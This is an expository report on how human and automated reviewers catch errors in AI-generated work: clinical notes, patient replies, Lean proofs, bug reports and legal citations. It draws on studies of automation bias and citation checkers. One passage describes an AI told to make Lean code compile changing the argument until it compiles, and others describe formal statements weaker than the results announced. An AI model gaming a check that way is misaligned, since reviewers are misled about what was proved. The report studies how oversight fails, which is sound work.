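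*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found significant errors in 19 (5.3%). If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had such an error, not counting any that the physicians missed.

In Taylor and colleagues' study, 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) went into the record unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. These figures don't measure the share of errors that physicians caught, because an unedited note may have been correct or may have gone unread, and a physician can rewrite half of a note for style and still miss a wrong dose.

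Clinicians correct facts as well as wording. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* analysed notes from 200 consultations and found that edits most often concerned orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), while only 7.2% concerned style. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 general practitioners in Britain who use ambient AI tools, 41% said they corrected nearly all their AI-generated documentation and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less.

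### Errors left after review

The clearest test of review involved replies to patients' messages, which AI also drafts for doctors to send under their own names. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 simulated messages, each with a drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately deal with the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited.

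If that range applies to each faulty draft, the doctors caught only 25% to 35% of the errors. According to Medical Economics, all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The sample was small, and the doctors may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and doctors who rarely see a faulty draft may be even less alert.

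The results are less stark in hospital records. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) compared AI-drafted summaries of 100 hospital stays with the ones clinicians had written at the time (*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*). Ten trainee doctors edited both versions without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions.

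The senior doctors rated the AI-drafted summaries as more complete but found more fabricated or mistaken details in them. They judged that the clinician-written summary had fewer such errors in 26% of 200 comparisons, and that the AI-drafted one had fewer in 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead doctors who are short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now. They did not count the errors before and after editing, so the catch rate is unknown.

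The system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Since the study, the system's developers have linked the facts in each draft to the clinical notes they came from. Like a lookup index, the links make checking easier, provided doctors follow them.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, followed how doctors handled one error in an AI draft. Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, took an hour's break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors removed the claim, and the least experienced left it in. A single error cannot establish a catch rate, and the doctors had an unusual advantage because they had just written their own notes on the same cases.

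Independent doctors gave the unedited AI drafts in Seoul an average of 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.38 after editing and 4.20 for notes written without AI. Finished notes can therefore improve even if the review adds little, as long as the drafts contain fewer errors than doctors would make on their own.

Human review worked much better on notes made by speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. An AI scribe's mistakes may be harder to catch, because they usually come in fluent, plausible sentences, whereas a misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly.

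Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page draws attention to them. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, give the example of a note that leaves out a patient's mention of breathlessness. The next clinician may not know that the subject came up. Clinicians also copy old notes into new ones, so a wrong dose can spread through a patient's record, much as an invented legal case spreads through court papers.

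The doctor who signs a note sometimes lacks the information to find an error in it. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. Ten of the mistakes misreported the patient's words, and one scribe repeated eight of these while the other repeated all ten. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language cannot correct such mistakes, however carefully they read the note.

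### Double checks of medication

Hospitals have long used a second person to catch errors, and many require two nurses to confirm the patient, drug and dose before giving certain high-risk medicines. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines given with double checking and 2.98 with single checking. If nothing else differed, the second nurse caught about 29% of the errors that the first had missed. The researchers doubted that such a small absolute difference mattered clinically.

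Other results are weaker. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria that let one nurse check medicines that had previously required two. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. These numbers are too small to show even a large effect, and incident reports include only errors that somebody noticed. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* concluded that there was too little evidence that double checking lowers error rates.

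One reason may be that the two checks are often not independent. Most of the comparative studies in that systematic review did not define independent checking or examine whether nurses did it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains that practice ranges from verifying separately to confirming what a colleague has already said, and hospital records may show a completed check in both cases. If the first nurse reads out a wrong dose and the second agrees, the record shows both names even though only one nurse calculated the dose. The review also lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague among the reasons nurses skip the check.

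Double checks may work better when they cover fewer things. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of newborn care units, found that double checks during drug preparation detected errors more effectively when units limited them to high-risk drugs than when they checked everything. The survey did not randomly assign policies to units, so the units may have differed in other ways. The finding agrees with advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US organisation, to use independent double checks selectively so that they do not become a ritual. The Swedish screening trial similarly reserved the second radiologist for the images most likely to show cancer.

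### Whether checking in medicine is intact

Cao's claim that verification in medicine remains intact rests on the studies by Small and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024). In the last of these, *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, a language model rewrote 50 discharge summaries for patients. Reviewers noted safety concerns in 18 of 100 reviews.

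The researchers arranged the review in each of these studies, so the studies cannot show that doctors still check AI drafts in ordinary practice. The pilot by Taylor and colleagues is better evidence for Cao on this point. Physicians changed something in 85% of the notes whose editing was tracked, so doctors have evidently not begun to accept every draft as it stands.

The little evidence available on whether second readers catch most errors is not encouraging. Doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in the text they reviewed, and trainees given three minutes per summary left more mistakes in AI-drafted text than in text written by other clinicians. Checking also varies across medicine. Breast screening has two readers, a procedure for disagreements and a count of missed cancers, while a clinical note may have one hurried reader and no follow-up.

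Cao's explanation also assumes that a danger to patients gives doctors a reason to check. Most doctors care about their patients, but the patient suffers the harm from a wrong note, and nobody may trace that harm to the doctor who signed it. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability were among those who reported spending more effort on corrections. Some of them also had more complex cases to document, so scrutiny may not be the only cause.

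Hospitals could measure the catch rate directly by recording a random sample of consultations, with patients' consent, and having independent clinicians compare each recording with the AI draft and the signed note. Errors that appear in the draft but not in the signed note are the ones the signer caught. Sorin and Klang would also follow the remaining errors into later notes, referrals and orders to see whether anyone corrects them and whether they affect the patient's care.

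## Software and mathematics, where a machine can check part of the work

A computer can check parts of a program or a mathematical proof without a human reader, whereas a clinician has to compare a medical note with what the patient said. These checks are easy to repeat, and their results don't depend on who wrote the work. People still have to decide whether the program does what its users need and whether the proof establishes the theorem its author claims to have proved.

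### What compilers and tests establish

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, for example by calling a function that does not exist. An invented function is the software equivalent of a fabricated citation, and the compiler looks it up every time without anyone having to decide to. (In some languages, such as Python, the error appears only when the program reaches that line.)

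An automated test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the programmer expects. A passing test shows only that the program gave the expected answer for that input.

Suppose a law firm wants a program to flag claims filed after the two-year limit that ended Mata's suit. The program flags any claim filed more than 730 days after the accident. It passes its two tests, one for a claim filed after one year and one for a claim filed after three. But a passenger hurt on 1 September 2019 who sues on 1 September 2021, the last permitted day, has waited 731 days because 2020 was a leap year, so the program wrongly flags the claim as late. A test for a claim filed on that day would have exposed the bug.

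A misunderstanding of the law could survive that test as well. The Montreal Convention counts the two years from the aircraft's arrival, which on an overnight flight may be the day after the accident. A programmer who thinks the period starts with the accident will put the same mistake into the program and the tests, so the program will pass. This can also happen when one AI model writes both, so somebody has to read the treaty to catch the mistake.

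Teams can count some of the errors that tests and human reviewers miss by recording reverts, which are accepted changes that they later undo. As a measure of missed errors, reverts have much the same weaknesses as interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. A team may undo a sound change because its plans have changed, and a bug that nobody notices never leads to a revert. A fair comparison of AI-written and human-written code would also need to account for the time reviewers spent on each, because extra review could hide a higher error rate in the original code.

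### False vulnerability reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its maintainers used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws. According to Cao, AI-generated reports made up about 20% of those the project received in 2025, and the share of all reports that were valid fell to roughly 5%. The maintainers therefore had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw. If each took two hours, that would be 40 hours of work per flaw. They could not safely skip any, because ignoring a real flaw might leave users open to attack.

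AI-generated reports account for only part of the problem. Of every 100 reports, about 95 were invalid and about 20 came from AI. Even if all 20 were worthless, removing them would have raised the valid share only to 6.25%, or 5 out of 80. The maintainers may have failed to recognise some other AI-generated reports. But anyone, with or without a chatbot, could send a weak report with little effort and hope for a reward.

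Cao reports that curl's maintainer was considering dropping the rewards or restructuring the programme. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. A court can fine a lawyer for a false filing, but curl has little power over a stranger on the internet, so it removed the financial incentive instead. But people who spend days finding a real flaw also lose their reward.

Projects could also require senders to include a short program that triggers the flaw, which maintainers could run in minutes. This would shift much of the work of checking to the sender. But some real flaws are hard to demonstrate this way, and a person would still have to decide whether the behaviour is dangerous.

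### What a proof checker establishes

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and every step of its proof as code. Its core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. The kernel has had at least one bug that could have let an invalid step through, but it is far more reliable than a person reading thousands of pages.

Lean can find mistakes that human readers have missed. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes how a team led by the AI company Axiom Math translated one of the longest proofs in mathematics into Lean. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About a hundred people proved it over several decades, in thousands of journal pages. The team found a problem in one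 published argument and had to use a different one.

However, Lean checks the proof of whatever statement the file contains, which may not be the one the author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post's Lean version says:

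for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because natural numbers in Lean include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as properly written but will reject any proof of it, so the author would eventually notice the error.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can be true. If the file stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for n = 4, Lean would accept a correct proof, since that case is true and Fermat proved it in the seventeenth century. Someone could then announce that Lean had checked the whole theorem when it had checked only a small part. This is similar to citing a real court case for a point it does not support.

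Such gaps occurred in the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, some of which came with Lean code. Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

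Reading the statement can be a large job. In the Lean version of the classification theorem, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the theorem's list. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Lean accepted a proof of it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. But a definition that let in too many groups could leave the theorem true and weaker than intended.

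Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic generated 13 million lines of Lean code to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Xena's author to look at it. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people could not repeat that check at home, though they could look up a legal citation.

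### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Most readers learn a proof from the written paper, which may follow a different argument from the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They point out that an AI system told to produce Lean code that compiles may change the argument until the code compiles. The compiled code therefore does not show that the original written proof was correct.

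They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, so no program can translate all such texts faithfully. A mathematician can still compare one paper with one Lean file, and a program could still translate most ordinary papers well.

How much a mismatch between a written proof and its Lean version matters depends on what the reader wants. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that Leonardo de Moura, a co-founder of the organisation that develops Lean, considers mistakes in stating a problem serious but is less worried by differences in how a proof is argued. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean and the proof compiles, the theorem is true even if the written argument is wrong. But someone who wants to use the method elsewhere could still waste months on the flawed written version.

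Cole reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich built a tool called HumanLean to make Lean proofs easier to compare with papers. Human reviewers found no mismatches in the nine papers the group tested. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a tool that produced mismatches in 13% of papers would still have about a 28% chance of producing none in nine.

### The Yang–Mills review

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and "exists" means that it is mathematically well defined. This is half of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize. The other half, the mass gap, is still open.

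In *New Member*, a July post on a Lean forum, Washburn (2025) offered a 9,250-line Lean proof of both halves of the Yang–Mills problem and asked for feedback. The proof used no extra axioms and no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing step in Lean. But it relied on a framework Washburn had developed, so readers still had to judge whether its definitions described Yang–Mills theory. Mathematicians continued to treat the problem as open.

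A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed OpenAI's proof. One member, Arthur Jaffe, was especially well placed to say what the prize problem was, because he and Witten wrote its official description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that they had to judge "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

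The formal statement that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the object it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Rerunning Lean could not have revealed the weakness, because the proof of the weaker statement was valid. Earlier, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues had described their work as comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the informal one.

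The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean cannot detect this, because a formal proof can be complete without naming anyone whose ideas it uses. Finding an omission takes a reader who knows the literature. Those whose work was left out have the strongest reason to look, but they can do so only once the proof is public.

This was one argument against the committee's decision to keep the material private during the review. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported on 5 November that mathematicians were pressing for the material's release. The committee hoped to publish the Lean version the following week, but 1,147 pages would not be released until later.

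Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay because it lets readers see a result together with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they accepted that the group applying such a policy should not set it. On 25 November they released everything they still held, marked it as unassessed and listed the problems they knew about. This seems a reasonable compromise, since outsiders can start checking immediately and know that the committee has not approved the material.

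### Testing whether authors understand their papers

Few results get five eminent reviewers. Conference committees review most work in theoretical computer science. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the most important conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and its public list showed 1,665 for the 2027 meeting.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* had predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The programme committee has 99 members, and the number of papers per member has risen from about eight to 17. Each paper normally needs several readers. Submissions have grown at other conferences too. ICLR's went from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year, and fabricated references have also got past its referees.

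The committee adopted several rules as experiments:

- No author may appear on more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- At least one author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how.

The limit of five stops one person from submitting dozens of papers. It has little effect if the extra submissions come from many people with one or two papers each, which may be why the total rose so much despite the rule.

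Publishing submissions lets outsiders look for errors before the committee decides, and lets reviewers use language models without leaking confidential work. Under the STOC call for papers, every listed author must be human and is responsible for the submission. OpenAI's 722 papers, by contrast, each list only "OpenAI" as the author, so a reader with a question does not know which person to ask (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026).

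The video is there because a correct paper may still make a poor conference talk. STOC exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other, and the committee worries that people can now generate a paper on an important problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such authors could not answer basic questions about their work. They are also the first people to check it, and if they don't understand a theorem, they are unlikely to notice that the paper proves a weaker one.

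The rule also adds work for authors but little for reviewers. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the presenter to be visible and forbid an AI-generated presentation. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, and they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

A recording is a weak test of understanding. Authors can use AI to prepare their slides, and a fluent speaker could learn a script without being able to answer a question about it. A nervous speaker with an excellent result could lose a place. Live questions would be a better test, but half an hour of questions for each of 1,665 papers would take more than 800 hours. To compare the two methods, the committee could question a random sample of authors and check whether their answers match the impression their videos gave.

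### Whether mechanical checks save human attention

In the Yang–Mills review, Lean checked the validity of the formal proof, so the experts could spend their time on the definitions, the strength of the theorem and the credit owed to others. Without Lean, they would first have had to look for mistakes in more than a thousand pages.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that the overall effect is harmful. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, which requires scarce human attention. They describe OpenAI's release, which claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, as "industrial pollution". OpenAI's models averaged about three hours per result. If an expert needed a 40-hour week to study each paper, all 722 would take about 16 working years.

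Their argument is weakest on whether a theorem is true, because a compiled Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem establishes that even if nobody has understood the proof. It is stronger on the work Lean can't do. People still have to check that the theorem is stated correctly and decide whether the result matters, and models can produce papers much faster than experts can do either.

Whether reviewers gain time depends on how fast submissions grow. Suppose a referee spends 15 hours checking that a paper is correct and five hours judging what it means and whether it is important. If Lean does the checking, the referee can review four papers in the time one used to take. That leaves time for harder questions if submissions double, but if they rise sixfold, referees have only about three hours and 20 minutes per paper for a judgement that needs five hours.

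A conference could protect that time by requiring Lean code for every paper, but the gain would be smaller than in this example because referees would also have to read the formal statements. Authors in areas where Lean lacks the basic definitions would also have far more work than others. The Yang–Mills committee is already short of time, even though a computer checks the formal proofs. It has received several other submissions on the same theory and says it cannot promise to review each one.

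## Experiments on human reviewers and automatic citation checkers

Researchers have measured catch rates by planting errors in experiments with radiologists, other doctors and students, and in tests of software that checks citations.

### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

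| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. Even so, they misread over half of those images. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found much less bias among those with more training, although the trainees judged written descriptions rather than images.

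Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists rate the same images without suggestions, so some of the 12 may have been hard anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, also notes that the system was simulated. The results show how people react to advice they think comes from AI, not how well they work with a real product.

A pilot study published in July 2026 tested how a real AI product affected the reading of mammograms. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again with it at least six weeks later, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The AI failed to mark the cancer in 14 of the cases. In those cases, the readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers without AI and 39% with it.

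The readers handled false alarms better. When the AI marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% without AI. Readers can inspect a mark and reject it, but they have nothing to inspect when a mark is missing. The study had few readers, and all of them read without AI first. Two-thirds of the cases had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred women in the Swedish screening trial.

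### Doctors who saw wrong diagnoses

Doctors also make more mistakes when a chatbot's written advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

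Doctors who saw only the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. Training evidently did not prevent the errors from lowering doctors' scores, but the trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether training reduced the effect.

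A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings on 72 AI-trained doctors who used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some of the doctors saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, averaged from three other language models. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

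This suggests that a second automatic check can help people notice errors. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so other models may have spotted them more easily than they would spot mistakes that language models tend to share. The trial also can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the rating of each case made the difference.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which accuracy fell in only 0.6% of observations after pathologists used AI. The AI therefore seldom did harm in the trial, but the figure doesn't measure how often pathologists caught its errors, because it is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. If an AI system is wrong in 1% of cases, a pathologist who accepts every mistake will lose accuracy in at most 1% of cases.

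People also defer to AI more when its advice is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. If lawyers behave the same way, this is another reason to expect them to catch fewer misrepresented sources than invented cases.

### When an aid seldom fails

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong in a quarter to a half of cases. Real tools usually fail less often, which may give people less reason to check. The closest evidence on this comes from a 1990s experiment for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka. *Automation* reports that 80 students operated a simple flight simulator in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others.

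The students could have caught every failure by watching their gauges and map. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

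Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this well, since the students estimated that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Knowing that a tool makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people check it.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events against 83.7 for the others. An organisation that measured only overall performance would approve of the aid and might not notice that its staff had become much worse at catching events the aid missed.

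Skitka did not vary how often the aid failed, so the experiment does not show that the rarity of failures caused the lapses. Testing this would require people to use the same tool at different error rates. That is time-consuming, because if only 1% of items contain an error, a reviewer has to read about 1,000 items to encounter ten.

### Accountability and rewards

In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, unless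 the researchers held them accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator had no significant effect. Pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add little. The pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But this doesn't prove that feeling accountable prevents errors, because careful people may both feel more accountable and check more.

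Lawyers who sign briefs are more like the pilots than the students, because the duty is already part of their job. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that another signature or certificate would make them check more, unless it changed what they felt responsible for.

Paying people to be accurate has had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus made unaided raters more accurate on examples that the AI got wrong. But raters who could see the AI's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on those examples, even with a bonus. Raters who saw only search results and evidence showed no sign of relying on the AI too much, so hiding the verdict seems to have prevented overreliance better than the bonus did.

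The way a reward works also matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that "dynamic" incentives reduced reliance on bad advice and improved performance, while "static" ones led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. Paying staff for each reported error might create a similar problem to the static incentives, because they could report trivial errors and skip the difficult ones.

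### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another possible remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology do this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each doctor answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

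The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions (65%).

When doctors in those 48 decisions thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own answer 23 out of 25 times, compared with only 8 out of 23 when they thought at least one source did. The sample is small, and doctors already inclined to change their minds may have been quicker to see support in the sources. Still, the results suggest that a link to a real document can make a wrong answer more convincing, even to someone who has opened the document.

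Every doctor answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the study can't show whether this order helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders. Doctors did better than with conventional resources whether they got the AI's opinion first or second. That supports using AI, but does not show that judging first makes people better at rejecting its mistakes. Judging first also lets a hospital count how often doctors abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

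Changing how the AI presents its answer may not help reviewers catch its errors. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations reduced doctors' accuracy even when they came with visual explanations. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. They did 17.4 points better where the AI was right, but did not improve significantly where it was wrong.

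### How well software finds bad citations

Automatic checkers don't get bored or trust an old colleague, but they make errors of their own. Researchers usually describe their performance with three measures. Recall is the same as the catch rate, and the other two are:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if a checker finds most errors and most of its flags are correct.

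Liu and colleagues tested five language models in a system with search tools, along with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 390 of their 1,300 excerpts. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors (recall), but only 40.8% of its flags were correct (precision), giving it an F1 score of 55.0%. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct, so its F1 score was higher, at 68.8%.

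| Type of error | Share GPT-5 found | Share Claude Code found |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference from different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented source | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Claude Code has the higher F1, but the better choice depends on the user. A lawyer about to file a brief may prefer GPT-5, since missing an invented case could be far worse than looking up a real one. A court clerk screening hundreds of briefs may prefer the checker with fewer false alarms.

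Many of the problems come from limited access to case law. The page numbers for many cases are available only in the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis, and about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved lacked page numbers or usable text. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of the 132 genuine citations in the test that were missing from CourtListener, the free archive, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66%. A checker connected to a commercial database might do much better, but most self-represented litigants would not have access to it.

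The planted errors also differ from those in real filings. Liu and colleagues fabricated citations by naming law reports that do not exist, which makes them easier to detect than the citation to *Varghese*, which led to a real page. Their misquotations changed only one or two words, so they may be harder to detect than quotations a chatbot has invented entirely. Half of the excerpts had at most two citations, while the longest brief they collected had over 1,000. Even on these short excerpts, GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit in nearly 30% of cases.

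The checker did find more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in these briefs before ChatGPT existed, mostly misspelled names and wrong numbers, so it can help with human errors too.

### Whether newer models make fewer errors

In Liu and colleagues' drafting test, GPT-5.1 invented citations about five times as often as the best GPT-4o version, a difference too large to be due to chance. The prompts were based on real filings that contained fabricated citations, so the rates may be higher than for an average legal task. Better models could still leave fewer bad citations to catch, as the test covered ChatGPT's default models, not the best ones available.

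Demir tested newer models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model read passages from court opinions that cite a case and had to choose from a list what the cited case had decided. Demir had removed the right answer from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, so for those the model should have chosen "none of these".

The six text-generating models wrongly picked one of the listed answers on 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, the oldest) of those questions. Choosing from a list is easier to score than drafting a brief, but it isn't what lawyers usually ask for, so these percentages are not comparable with Liu and colleagues' rates. The models were also inexpensive and run on low reasoning settings, and stronger models may more often answer that no authority fits.

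Demir also tested models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked an option in 30% of the questions where none was right, but rejected the right answer in 26% of the others. The number of wrong citations halved when a text-generating model's answer was accepted only if one of these models agreed with it. The two kinds of model evidently make somewhat different mistakes, though a person still has to check the answers on which they disagree.

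Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering have similar problems. Demir cites *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that commercial tools, some of them advertised as free of hallucinations, gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. The figures describe older products, but in October 2026 a federal court was still dealing with filings whose author had copied legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

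### Real cases cited for the wrong point

Misrepresented sources are harder to test because someone has to decide what a case supports. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took about 2,750 citations from court opinions and briefs and assumed they were sound. Verma then replaced the cited case in some and changed only the page number in others. Fourteen versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini judged whether the cited text supported the claim.

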